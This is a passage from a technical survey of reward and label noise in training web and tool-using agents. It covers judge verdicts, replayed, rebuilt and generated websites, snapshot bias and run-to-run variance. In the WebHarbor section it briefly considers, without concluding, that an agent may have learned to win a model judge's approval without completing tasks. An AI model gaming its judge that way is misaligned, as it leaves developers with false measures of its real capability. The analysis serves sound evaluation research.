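All the faults in this study were the agent's, so the results don't show whether a judge can tell a bad action from a bad response by the site. A developer could test this with the same pairing by taking a clean run, inserting a time-out after a correct click, and comparing the judge's scores for that click in the two versions. The scores should be the same, and they automatically would be if the judge scored each action before it was taken.

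### Sending an agent to inspect the result

If the record doesn't contain the evidence, another agent can look for it. *PRORE* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a general language model to plan an inspection and a second agent to carry it out. If the task was to delete an expense called "Rental Income", for example, the second agent opens the app and searches for that expense. The general model then compares the findings with what the first agent did and decides whether the task succeeded.

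On Android tasks, ProRe's verdicts were correct for 93.7% of runs on average across three agents, 5.3 points more than the best of four judges that only read the record. On 46 web tasks, ProRe was correct for 93.5% and the best of these judges for 87.0%, a difference of three tasks. Inspecting is easier than doing the original task. On the AndroidWorld benchmark, the same agent completed 67% of inspections in about six steps, but 54% of the original tasks in about fifteen. A ProRe verdict costs about 6 cents, compared with 1 to 2 cents for the other judges.

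How useful such a verdict is depends on how often the agent succeeds. Dai and colleagues derive a formula for repeated attempts that includes the share of accepted runs that really succeeded:

$$\Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p_a\, p_c}{p_a\, p_c + (1-p_a)(1-p_c)}$$

where $p_a$ is the agent's success rate and $p_c$ is the judge's accuracy, which the formula assumes to be the same for successful and failed runs. With an accuracy of 93.7%, the share is 96% for an agent that succeeds 60% of the time. For an agent that succeeds 8% of the time, about the rate of the weakest agent in their tests, it is only 56%.

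On a live site, the state may have changed by the time the inspecting agent arrives. Suppose the first agent reserves the room correctly, but the site releases unpaid reservations after 15 minutes. If the inspecting agent arrives after 20 minutes, it finds no booking, and the correct press of the reserve button gets a bad label. If the first agent fails but a parallel run on the same account books the room, the first agent's wrong steps can get good labels.

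If such changes happen at random once an hour on average, the chance of at least one during a delay of $d$ minutes is $1-e^{-d/60}$. The chance is under 2% for a one-minute delay and 63% for an hour. Dai and colleagues start the inspection right after the first agent finishes, which helps, but they did not test what happens when something else changes the state in between. An immediate inspection can also miss a new booking if the site takes a few minutes to list it.

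Looking for a dated record of an event is safer than checking the current state. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, the task is to take two photos, and the second agent finds two taken since 11:00, so old photos can't count as new ones. For the hotel, the equivalent would be a confirmation email with the time of the booking, because the email still exists if someone later cancels the room.

The second agent can change the app's state while inspecting it, so ProRe's instructions tell the general model to ignore anything that agent saved or edited by accident. To run several inspections in parallel, ProRe repeats the first agent's recorded actions on separate simulated phones. Repeating a booking this way on a live hotel site would book several rooms, and some of the repeated bookings might fail by chance.

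Even a perfect inspection shows only whether the booking exists. If there is no booking, the judge must still decide whether the agent or the server was at fault before labeling the steps.

### The dispute over checklists

Zhang and colleagues argue that task checklists like Web-Shepherd's fail when a site's layout or the meaning of its controls changes. Their model, WebArbiter, instead works out its criteria from the task and the current page each time it compares two actions.

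In one of their examples, the agent has to create a milestone (a dated goal for a project) in GitLab. The checklist includes finding this option under "Project information", although the agent can get there directly through "Issues". Web-Shepherd therefore ranks the detour higher, while WebArbiter selects "Issues". Because the checklist item specifies a route as well as a goal, it would also fail if GitLab moved the option to another menu. Nothing moved in this example, however, and an item that said only "create the milestone" would have avoided the problem.

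WebArbiter's overall lead on WebPRMBench, where a model has to pick the one correct action out of five, comes mostly from unfamiliar sites:

| Source of the pages | Web-Shepherd (8B) | WebArbiter (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 73.7% | 89.5% |
| WebArena | 43.9% | 68.7% |
| AssistantBench | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| WorkArena | 25.5% | 70.2% |

Both models learned from Mind2Web tasks, so the other three rows show how well they transfer to new sites. Random guessing would score 20%, and Web-Shepherd does little better than that on WorkArena, a set of office tasks. (The AssistantBench row covers only 30 steps.)

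This is good evidence that WebArbiter does better on sites it hasn't seen. It is much weaker evidence about sites that change, because every test item is a fixed page and no site appears both before and after a redesign. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the checklist, since the two models differ in their training and in whether they score actions singly or in pairs.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of WebArbiter to explain its choices without first stating criteria. Compared with the version that states criteria, it scored higher on Mind2Web (94.3%) but lower on WebArena (41.5%) and WorkArena (44.6%). Explicit criteria therefore seem to help with transfer, at least when the model derives them from the current page.

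WebArbiter also guided agents through WebArena-lite better than Web-Shepherd, beating its published results by 6.2 points when GPT-4o-mini proposed the actions and by 6.4 points when GPT-4o did. The exception was managing an online store, where most steps follow a standard pattern. On those tasks, Web-Shepherd's checklist did slightly better with GPT-4o-mini and equally well with GPT-4o.

The layout of these test sites also stays the same. To test the objection directly, both models could judge the same tasks on several versions of one site, such as those in *TimeWarp*.

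### When the same judge changes its verdict

A judge can give different verdicts on the same recorded run. Mohammadi sampled the step-checking judge three times on each of the 400 runs, and the verdicts differed on 43. Taking a majority vote did not measurably improve detection, because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and all three samples missed 32 of those 42.

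Turning off random sampling doesn't guarantee the same label later. The judge that saw only the request and reply used no random sampling, but when Mohammadi ran it again on a newer version of the software that runs the model, it repeated its earlier verdict on only 289 of the same 400 runs. The share of hidden faults it flagged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. A developer who adds new labels to an old dataset should therefore have the judge regrade some of the old runs to check that the old and new labels are comparable.

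Scores vary more when the judge's criteria also change. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, evaluated the same setup 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a benchmark for agents that call tools, and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. They say such instability arises because a language model writes new scoring criteria each time and because the judge's verdicts vary.

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this range implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. An agent that is truly 5 points better than another would then get the lower score in about a quarter of single comparisons. The judge may not cause all of this spread. If the agent also repeats the tasks for each evaluation, variation in its actions and in the tools' behavior contributes too.

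Writing new criteria for each run is especially harmful when developers compare steps from different runs. If one checklist includes reading the cancellation terms and another does not, skipping the terms gets a bad label in one run and a good label in the other. A developer can avoid this by writing the criteria once for each task and reusing them. But if the reused checklist leaves out the cancellation terms, skipping them gets a good label in every run, and repeated judging won't reveal the mistake.

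Developers who control the environment can check the outcome without a judge. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares how the state of simulated apps changed during a run with how the task should have changed it. Repeating this comparison on the same run always gives the same result. Language-model judges separately assess how the agent and the simulated user behaved.

In Tool-Veritas, a benchmark by Vaghasiya and colleagues, the judge assesses qualities such as clear communication only after the required state checks have passed, and it can't overrule a failed check. The benchmark's verdicts matched those of experts in 95.5% of cases.

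State checks can still be consistently wrong. Vaghasiya and colleagues audited 496 tasks from four existing tool-calling benchmarks and found 92 verdicts that experts disagreed with. Some came from judges that accepted unfinished work, and others from overly strict state checks that rejected valid results. State checks also require access to the site's data, so they can't be used on someone else's live site.

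## Frozen, replayed and rebuilt websites

A developer who runs a private copy of a website can read its database, start every rollout from the same state and decide when the site changes. A copy of a site, or of its tools' responses, is called a snapshot when it replaces the live version. Developers can replay recorded traffic, rebuild a real site with a working database, or generate a fictional site. All three methods keep outages, bot checks and drift out of the rollouts, but each causes some correct actions to fail, and the affected actions differ by method.

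### Replaying recorded traffic

A browser loads a page by sending many requests to the site's servers. A replay system stores the response to each request and returns it when the same request comes again. Deciding which requests count as the same is hard. On the hotel site, a search request contains the city, the dates, the current time and a token that identifies the session. The time and the token change on every visit, so an exact match would fail even if the agent repeated the recorded search.

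Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *WEBLICA*, automated the solution at Apple. Their Weblica-Cache pipeline works as follows:

1. An agent built on the model Qwen3-VL-32B attempts a task on the live site while software records all the traffic.
2. The software plays the session back and notes every request that finds no stored response. It pairs each one with the most similar recorded request to see which parameters changed between visits.
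3. From these pairs, the pipeline writes rules for that site. The rules strip the changing parameters from the cache key, which is the part of a request that the software uses to look up a response. The pipeline also invents responses for requests that don't affect the task, such as visitor statistics.
4. The software tests the rules by replaying the session with no network connection.
5. The task stays in the collection only if the agent can complete it under replay.

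The tasks came from a pool covering 146,000 websites, and 15,600 tasks passed with their recorded sites. In these environments, two rollouts that send the same requests receive the same pages, so prices, adverts and A/B tests no longer vary between them. The final reward can still be wrong, because Kar and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether a run had succeeded, and its verdicts matched people's 88% of the time.

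Replay also adds its own error, because it has no response to an action that nobody recorded. Suppose the recording agent ticked the free-cancellation filter and opened the third hotel. During training, another agent sorts the hotels by price, which works on the live site. The replay has no sorted list to return, so the rollout probably fails. Every later rollout that sorts the list fails the same way, so the label for sorting settles near zero. The labels then favor the recorded route over other routes that are just as good.

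When Weblica finds no exact match, it tries progressively looser ones. This can make some actions work that would otherwise fail, but too loose a match could return the wrong page. For example, if the rules ignored the page number, the "next page" button would show the same hotels again. Feng and colleagues' method for grouping pages had a similar trade-off between splitting equal states and merging different ones.

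A recording also has no working database behind it. If the agent saves a hotel as a favorite and then opens its favorites, the replay can only return the list from the recorded session.

Some sites suit replay much better than others. *WebArxiv*, by Sun, Shi and Chen (2025), stores pages from arXiv, the online archive of research papers. A crawler follows links from arXiv's category pages and saves each page with its style sheets and scripts, and a fixed version of the browser redraws the pages offline. The copies stay faithful because arXiv's servers send the main pages complete, so scripts in the visitor's browser don't have to fill them in. arXiv also has little personalization, and most tasks involve reading rather than changing anything.

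Even so, many tasks were time-sensitive. Of 1,000 candidate tasks, Sun and colleagues removed 225 as too similar to others, 98 that they couldn't annotate and 167 that had expired, which left 510. Among the 200 candidates about finding papers, 62 had expired. A snapshot can keep an old answer correct on the stored pages indefinitely, but removing expired tasks still helps anyone who wants to use the labels on the live site, where the answer has changed.

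### Stored responses for tools

Tool calls are easier to replay than clicks because each call specifies its function and arguments. StableToolBench, a 2024 benchmark for agents that call web services, stored real responses and used a language model to simulate responses to calls that had none stored. Simulation lets the rollout continue, but the simulated response may be false, and a sensible next step based on it may get a low label.

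Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to store enough responses in advance for *Cloud-OpsBench*, a benchmark for agents that diagnose faults in cloud software. They explain that on a live system, the same deliberately created fault can last longer or affect more services in one run than in another, because its effects depend on traffic, scheduling and retries. They therefore created each fault once on a live cluster of servers and checked that it had the intended effects. They then ran 12 diagnostic tools with the arguments valid for that case and stored every response.

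The benchmark has 754 cases covering 57 types of fault. Cases have an average of 599 stored responses for the smaller of two test applications and 1,708 for the larger. Before looking up a response, the software rewrites equivalent requests in a common form. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the stored responses contain all the facts needed for each diagnosis.

This works because the tools are read-only. If an agent could also restart services or edit settings, a tool's correct response would depend on everything the agent had changed. With five possible changes at each of four steps, there could be $5^4 = 625$ histories, each with its own set of responses. Cloud-OpsBench avoids this problem by asking agents to find faults but not repair them.

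The store may still lack answers to some valid questions, in which case the tool returns an error or an empty result. An empty result distorts the label more than an error does. If the agent asks for a service's error logs and receives nothing, it may reasonably conclude that the service is healthy and look elsewhere. That step will get a low label, even though missing data in the store caused the mistake.

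Fixed responses do make another kind of step label possible. For each case, annotators listed the facts that support the diagnosis, which they call milestones, and the tool responses that establish each one. A rule such as

$$M_1 \land \big[M_2 \lor (M_3 \land M_4)\big]$$

means that a complete investigation needs the first fact, plus either the second or both of the others. A developer could use this to credit a tool call for establishing a fact, whatever the agent concludes at the end.

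Wang and colleagues used the milestones to score whole investigations. GPT-5 gave the correct diagnosis with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on the other. Labels based only on the final answer would have rewarded the steps in all those runs.

### Rebuilding a real site with a working database

A rebuilt site can respond to actions in any order because it has its own code and data. *WebHarbor* (2026) is a set of 153 such copies with 3,518 tasks. In the team's trials on the original sites, bot detection had blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, and site changes had made 22% of WebVoyager tasks outdated. On the copies, resetting a site takes about seven seconds, and each run starts with the same data. (Runs can still differ after an identical reset, if only because the agent samples its actions.)

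Rebuilding all of a site like Amazon isn't feasible, so each copy is built around the tasks it has to support. Coding agents write the pages and a small database, attempt the tasks, and add any missing pages or functions. They also add plausible wrong options, so that the right product isn't the only one listed. People then compare the copy with the original and carry out every task themselves, usually over two or three rounds of one to two hours each.

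The human checks matter because, in a pilot with 26 sites, 13 had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing. A broken "reserve" button is worse for labels than a server fault on a live site because it fails in every rollout. Some differences from the real sites are deliberate. For example, interactive maps and live price displays may be simplified or static.

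WebHarbor offers an unusually direct comparison between training on copies and training on live sites. Its 4-billion-parameter agent started from the same model as the agent in *OpenWebRL* and used the same training method and the same GPT-4.1 judge for rewards. OpenWebRL's agent trained on 2,102 tasks on 704 live sites, while WebHarbor's trained on 2,288 tasks on its copies. The table gives their success rates:

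| Training | WebVoyager (live) | Online-Mind2Web (live) | WebArena (test sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 60.2% | 47.0% | 26.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on live sites | 74.1% | 67.0% | 20.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on WebHarbor | 81.2% | 70.4% | 28.8% |

The agent learned skills on the copies that transfer to live sites. WebVoyager is the stricter test of this because WebHarbor's training excluded all 15 WebVoyager sites. The agent had practiced on copies of many Online-Mind2Web sites, though not on the same tasks.

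The lead over live training is less certain. The live-site scores in the first two rows come from OpenWebRL's paper, so the agents were tested on the sites at different times, and invalid runs, such as those stopped by a CAPTCHA, don't count. On the WebArena sites, which do not drift, the 8.4-point difference between the two trained agents is statistically significant. Cleaner labels may have contributed to this difference, but so may WebHarbor's many tasks that require logging in or changing stored data, which live training sets mostly lack.

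The gains also look smaller when a program checks the outcome. On the two live benchmarks, where language models judge success, the WebHarbor agent beat its starting model by 21 and 23 points. On WebArena, where programs judge success, it gained 2.7 points, or about six tasks out of 226. On WebHarbor's own test set, it gained 6.0 points when a model judged success but only 0.9 points when programs did. The tasks differ in difficulty, so this doesn't prove that the agent learned to win a judge's approval without completing the task. But the training reward came from a judge that assessed the final answer, and freezing the site doesn't correct that judge's errors.

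Four agents also scored 4.4 to 18.8 points higher on WebHarbor's copies of the WebVoyager sites than on the live ones. The team attributes this to less drift and fewer access restrictions. The copies may also be easier because they contain much less than the originals. At least one agent's live score appears to exclude blocked runs already, so blocking probably doesn't explain its ten-point gap. All four agents ranked in the same order on both versions, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

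*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also automated the rebuilding. The software explores a live site and records what the page looked like before and after each action. A model builds a copy from this evidence, and a separate checker compares the finished copy with the original observations. If the evidence shows that the copy is wrong, the model repairs it. If the evidence is insufficient, the software returns to the live site to collect more.

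In 229 pairs of reports, the builder passed its own work 219 times, while the separate checker found real discrepancies in 39 of the pairs. On a copy of the travel site Ctrip, the repaired faults were in the destination search, saved booking drafts and the reset function. A faulty reset is especially harmful for rollouts, because a booking left over from one run could make the next run succeed or fail.

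The process produced 244 sites at an average recorded model cost of $2.63 each, excluding some calls. Sites that resist automated visitors are harder to copy. Of the 85 sites with construction records, 59 passed, 15 blocked the software, 6 failed and 5 had no report. The collection may therefore underrepresent the sites where bot checks cause the most label noise.

A copy can look right without working. On five sites that both WebAnything and WebHarbor had copied, reviewers compared 14 pages without knowing which project had made each copy. They preferred WebAnything's version 12 times and called the other two ties. But WebAnything's copies passed only 19 of 30 interaction tests, while WebHarbor's passed 23. For labels, a realistic page with a broken filter may be worse than a crude page with a working one, because a model trained on the realistic page will learn to avoid a filter that looks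 just like the one on the live site.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 5,856 runs from their sites. Its success on REAL, a set of simulated sites, rose from 22 to 31 of 91 tasks. On WebArena-Verified, a version of WebArena with more reliable checks, its success rate rose from 16.4% to 29.7% overall. Most of the gain came from tasks that change data, where success rose from 10.5% to 42.0%. On tasks that only retrieve information, success fell from 20.8% to 12.0%.

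Format errors may explain most of that fall. When Xie and colleagues ignored errors in the required answer format, the trained model passed 32.3% of the retrieval tasks. They did not rescore the original model this way, so it is unclear whether training helped or harmed retrieval. Both REAL and WebArena-Verified run on controlled sites, so these gains are weak evidence of performance on live sites.

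They also compared training data from different sets of copies. With similar numbers of runs, a model trained on WebAnything averaged 10.4% partial credit on long web tasks, and one trained on WebHarbor averaged 6.9%. However, those runs yielded different numbers of training examples, and out of 189 tasks, the WebAnything model fully completed only one and the WebHarbor model completed none.

### Generating sites that never existed

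Sites can be generated without a live original that permits copying. For Weblica-Synth, Kar and colleagues had the coding tool Claude Code write small websites, each designed around a skill such as choosing dates or filling in forms. They varied the type of business and the visual style because the sites otherwise came out much alike. The training set has 2,560 sites and 44,227 tasks. The sites have no server-side database, but they can store a shopping cart or a saved form in the browser during a session.

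Kar and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter agent trained only on the recorded sites with one trained only on the generated ones, using three live benchmarks:

| Training environments | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.6% | 21.8% | 24.1% |
| Recorded sites | 35.3% | 30.2% | 35.8% |
| Generated sites | 39.2% | 33.5% | 34.2% |

Training on generated sites gave better results than training on replayed sites on two benchmarks. The difference on DeepShop, a set of shopping tasks, is about as large as the standard deviation between repeats (1.7 points). The result fits the idea that missing responses make replayed sites less useful for training, but it doesn't isolate that cause, because the tasks and the skills they exercise also differ. Early attempts to mix the two types of site brought no further gain.

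*MintAct* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a later Apple project, had both types available but drew all 10,000 of its web tasks for reinforcement learning from the generated sites. Its 8-billion-parameter model, which also operates phones and desktop computers, scored 39.1% on Online-Mind2Web.

An action on the generated sites also takes only 0.05 to 0.15 seconds, compared with about 1.5 seconds before, partly because the software skips animations. This prevents stale actions and premature observations, but it also makes waiting for a page to load a wasted step. Waiting therefore gets a low label, even though it may be the right step on a slow live site.

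A larger danger is that the generated site doesn't work. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined 500 sites generated by a language model, with 6,842 tasks. The average site had 12.4 defects, of four kinds: broken links or unreachable pages, invalid content, facts that contradicted each other across pages, and missing controls or steps that made a task impossible. Only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible, meaning that some sequence of actions within a length limit could complete them.

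On an impossible task, every rollout fails, so even a perfect step gets a label of zero. Comparing runs gives no signal either, since they all have the same reward. A process reward model trained on many sites will score good steps too low. For example, if a step leads to success 80% of the time on working sites, but 51.4% of the tasks are impossible for reasons the model can't see, the average label for that step is $0.486 \times 0.8 \approx 0.39$.

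Zhang and colleagues check each site before training and repair what they find, starting with severe defects that cause others. Simple rules handle links and database fields, while language models look for contradictions and impossible tasks. The table compares this with simpler checks:

| Check before training | Feasible tasks | Tasks that people completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 36.9% |
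| Rules only | 53.2% | 27.2% |
| One language model | 70.4% | 54.3% |
| Full method | 94.8% | 91.4% |

With the full method, a step that succeeds 80% of the time on working sites would get an average label of about 0.76. The method takes about 18 minutes per site.

An agent trained with the full method succeeded on 58.7% of tasks on held-out generated sites. Without the check for impossible tasks, the share of feasible tasks fell to 75.6% and the agent's success to 38.5%. Even if the test sites lost feasible tasks in the same proportion, that alone would reduce success only to about 47%. This is good evidence that failures caused by a site can harm what the agent learns as well as lower its test score. Zhang and colleagues also report better transfer to WebArena, WebShop and MiniWoB++, but these are all controlled environments.

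Their sites also provide step labels without rollouts. For the hotel task, the software could check whether the agent has searched the right dates, chosen a room with free cancellation, entered the guest's name and created the booking. Let $\Psi(s)$ be the weighted share of such conditions that state $s$ satisfies. The reward for step $k$ is

$$r_k = \mathbf{1}[\text{task complete}] + \alpha\big(\Psi(s_{k+1}) - \Psi(s_k)\big) - \beta\,\epsilon_k - \eta$$

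where $\epsilon_k$ is 1 if the site rejects a change to its data and 0 otherwise, $\eta$ is a small cost per step, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. Over a whole run, the progress terms add up to $\alpha(\Psi(s_T) - \Psi(s_0))$, so the agent can't collect extra progress by repeatedly ticking and unticking a filter.

One source of noise remains in the term $\epsilon_k$. When an action should change stored data, a generative model proposes the change, and the software checks it against the site's rules. If the model proposes an invalid change after a correct click, the software rejects it and the agent receives the penalty, so the label records the simulator's error as the agent's.

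Other generators have similar quality problems. Yuan and colleagues generated 1,260 tasks for WebForge and had an agent replay each planned solution in a real browser. Only 934 (74.1%) passed. Their pipeline also deliberately adds pop-ups, cookie forms and delays, so generated sites need not be as clean as Weblica's. These disturbances give an agent practice, but the designer chooses how often they occur, and that frequency may differ from any real site's.

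### A snapshot is one draw

The main objection to all these copies is that they hide variation the agent will meet later. Every rollout on a frozen site shares the same draw of the environment, so a label can be almost exact for the snapshot but wrong for the live site.

In the booking example, pressing the reserve button succeeds 80% of the time when the server is healthy and 10% when it is faulty, for an average of 66% on the live site. A snapshot of the healthy site gives a label of 0.80. Suppose the site also has a request form that gets the room 70% of the time whether or not the server is healthy. Labels from the snapshot put the button above the form, although the form succeeds more often on the live site (70% versus 66%).

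Several snapshots would help, as separate draws do, if they were a fair sample of the site's conditions. But a rule that keeps only solvable tasks makes the sample unfair. Suppose a developer records the booking site many times and keeps each recording if one attempt succeeds. The share of kept recordings that come from the healthy server is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1} \approx 0.97$$

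and labels averaged over them approach 0.78, however many recordings there are. The button still ranks above the form. Keeping only solvable tasks removes impossible ones, which is usually desirable, but it also removes the outages that a careful agent should plan for. (Discarding failed runs on a live site can have the same effect.)

Snapshots also go out of date. Xie and colleagues haven't tested how well their copies match the original sites as those sites change, or what it would take to update the copies.

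### Training on several versions of a site

*TimeWarp* tests how much several snapshots help with changes in a site's interface. It has three sites, modeled on Wikipedia, a news service and a shop, each in six versions. The designs follow different periods of the web and draw on pages from the Internet Archive. Between versions, search boxes move, menus appear and disappear, and the steps needed to reach a goal can change. The underlying data and the 231 goals stay the same, and pairing each goal with the six versions of its site gives $231 \times 6 = 1{,}386$ tasks.

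The same agent can have very different success rates on different versions. Qwen-3 VL 8B, working from screenshots with numbered marks on the buttons and links, succeeded on 2.6% of tasks in its worst version and 21.4% in its best. When it worked from a text outline of the page, its success rate varied less, from 19.4% to 27.5%. A rollout-based label from one version could therefore be very inaccurate for another, especially if the agent works from screenshots.

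To collect training runs, people refined a plan for each task on a single version of the site. A stronger model then followed these plans on all six versions and completed 757 of 768 training tasks, even though the clicks differed between versions. This suggests that a label attached to a subgoal, such as finding the product's price, should stay valid longer than one attached to a particular click.

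The researchers then trained three models on some of the versions and tested them on version 6, a plain, minimal design. Only the last row of the table includes version 6 in the training data:

| Training versions | Qwen-3 4B | Qwen-3 4B Thinking | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 29.5% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 12.9% | 13.3% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 17.8% | 15.9% | 16.5% |
| 1 to 5 | 29.7% | 27.9% | 26.2% |
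| 1 to 6 | 38.5% | 26.9% | 27.5% |

Both Qwen models scored lower on version 6 after training on one version than with no training. Scores often fall further as the design differs more from the training version. After training on version 1, Qwen-3 4B scored 23.0% on that version, then 19.1%, 16.5%, 15.2% and 9.7% on versions 2 to 5.

Training on five versions worked much better than training on one for all three models, but the results were mixed compared with no training. Qwen-3 4B gained 6.7 points on version 6, which was unseen in training, while its Thinking variant, which reasons at greater length before acting, lost 1.6. Llama gained the most, but it could barely do the tasks beforehand. Adding version 6 to the training data raised Qwen-3 4B's score by another 8.8 points and made little difference to the other two.

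Some of the benefit may come from the amount of training data rather than its variety. Five versions provide about five times as many training runs as one, and *TimeWarp* reports that performance with this training method rises roughly in line with the number of examples. A fairer test would compare equal numbers of runs from one version and from five.

Training on the versions one after another didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers trained models on version 6 and then on version 1, performance on version 6 fell. A developer who updates an agent with each new snapshot may need to keep runs from older snapshots in the training data, at least while some visitors still see the old design.

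These results answer only part of the objection. Several snapshots can prepare an agent for a new layout, although the benefit depends on the model. *TimeWarp* keeps the data and the site's responses fixed, so it can't show whether snapshots prepare an agent for sold-out rooms, changed prices or a server that fails one time in five. It also trains agents by imitation, which leaves untested whether a process reward model trained on several versions of a site would score steps correctly on the next one.

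## Repeated runs and shared conditions

If a booking succeeds in one run and fails in the next, either the site or the agent behaved differently. Running the task more times gives a better average but doesn't show which varied. To find out, a developer has to run the agent several times under one set of site conditions, then several times under another, and compare the results.

### Measuring the luck share

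Sakib did this in a simulated back office, where an agent handles orders, refunds and support tickets by calling tools. A random seed determines which tool calls fail, so Sakib could repeat the same faults. For each of 16 tasks, Sakib generated eight environment draws and ran the agent eight times under each. This gives a table of 64 rewards per task, with one row per draw.

Variation within a row comes from the agent's sampling. Variation between the row averages comes mostly from the environment, but averages of eight runs would differ a little even if every draw were equally difficult. The estimate therefore subtracts the part that sampling explains:

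$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{env}} = \max\!\Big(0,\; s^2_{\text{rows}} - \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{M}\Big), \qquad \hat\lambda = \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{env}}}{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{env}} + \hat\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $s^2_{\text{rows}}$ is the variance of the row averages, $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ is the average variance within a row, and $M$ is the number of runs per row. The luck share $\lambda$ is the fraction of the total variance due to the environment. If $\lambda$ is 0, the agent does equally well on average under every draw, and if it is 1, the draw alone determines whether the agent succeeds.

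For the reserve button in the booking example, the row averages would have a variance of about 0.097. Subtracting $0.146/8 \approx 0.018$ for sampling variance recovers the environment variance of 0.078 and the luck share of 0.35. Because the formula replaces negative estimates with zero, a table of this size gives about 0.03 on average even when the environment has no effect.

Sakib set the simulator to inject a fault into one in four eligible tool calls. The luck share was 0.33 to 0.38 before training and 0.44 to 0.53 after it. One likely reason for the rise is that a trained agent makes fewer mistakes of its own, so faults account for more of the remaining variation. These figures are weak evidence about real websites, because Sakib had adjusted the simulator until luck had a noticeable effect. In an early version, the luck share was only 0.03.

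### How much identical runs differ

Most studies of repeated runs don't control the environment, so they measure the total variation without separating the environment's share from the model's. Some of the steadiest results come from live websites. *PersonaTrail* repeated its evaluation three times with two models and four methods, and the standard deviation of the success rate never exceeded 1.4 points. The models ran at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable next token instead of sampling. The paper therefore attributes the remaining variation mainly to changes on the live web.

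Live sites may add more noise than the benchmark's results suggest. Its makers had already removed sites that were hard to navigate reliably, including some with bot checks. Bot defences still stopped the agent in 3% to 18% of the analyzed failures, depending on the model. A block that occurs in every run causes no variation between runs, but it lowers the label of every step that leads to it.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaaS-Bench*, found much larger differences between runs on sites they controlled. Their benchmark has 106 long tasks on 23 business applications, which they reset to the same state before every run. On a task about a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 0%, 21% and 68% of the available points in three runs. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus earned 80%, 70% and 10%.

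Shi and colleagues attribute the swings to the agent's sampling, because one early choice, such as which application to open first, can use up the steps the agent needs later. They conclude that the environment can't be the cause. This is probably right for swings of that size, but a reset restores only the starting state, and loading times can still differ between runs. Shi and colleagues also chose these cases to illustrate the problem. On the same expense claim, another model scored 10% all three times. Across the benchmark, taking the best of three attempts raised the average score of four models by about 8 points.

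The largest of these studies is about programming. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The best and worst of the ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration.

Temperature 0 did not remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers batch requests can still change a model's output. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then continued with "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. It went on to search a single file and insert its fix in the wrong place in the first run, but searched the whole directory and solved the task in the second. Some of *PersonaTrail*'s variation may therefore come from its agents. Temperature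 0 can also make an agent worse. One model in the programming study solved 31.4% of the issues at its usual temperature and 20.4% at 0.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents 64 times per question on two sets of questions that require searching and reasoning. They report an intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between groups. Their groups are questions, so a high value means that the agent tends to get the same questions right every time. The luck share is also an intraclass correlation, but its groups are environment draws.

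The values ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest was for GPT-4o on the hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. In that case, 70% of the variance was between repeated attempts at the same question. That 70% includes variance from the agent's sampling, search tools that respond differently, requests that time out and mistakes by the judge, so it can't be used to estimate the luck share.

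The intraclass correlation can also mislead as a measure of consistency. On those hardest questions, it was 0.63 for GPT-5, which Mustahsan and colleagues describe as the more consistent model. But their figures imply that the variance between attempts at the same question was about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-4o was consistent in that it failed almost every question. GPT-5's correlation was higher because its success rate differed much more between questions.

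Grading also contributes some of the variation. When Ma and colleagues regraded the same recorded runs three times, the standard deviation was 0.8 to 0.95 points, similar to the 0.7 to 1.2 points they found when they repeated the runs.

### Why a stable average can hide results that flip

A success rate can barely move between runs while many individual tasks change from success to failure and back. Let $p_i$ be the agent's chance of success on task $i$. If the tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of the success rate over $n$ tasks is

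$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)}$$

One of *PersonaTrail*'s settings has about 765 tasks. If an agent had a 50% chance of succeeding at each task, its average score would have a standard deviation of only 1.8 points across runs, but two runs would disagree on half the tasks. One agent's observed standard deviation in this setting was 1.1 points, which would mean that about 19% of task outcomes change between two runs. This estimate is rough because it relies on three runs, but it shows that the average can stay steady while many individual outcomes change.

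In the programming study, one agent solved 34.4% of the issues on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of the issues at least once and 15.5% every time. It solved the other 37.4% in some attempts but not others, so any label based on a single run of those issues depended on which run the developer recorded.

Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, found the same pattern at a finer scale. They ran one financial research agent seven times on 18 questions and graded its answers against 149 criteria. The third run met 120 criteria and the fourth met 123, but the fourth met 12 that the third had missed and missed 9 that the third had met. The total cost of the two runs differed by less than 1%, while the cost of individual questions in the fourth run ranged from 0.16 to 2.52 times their cost in the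 third.

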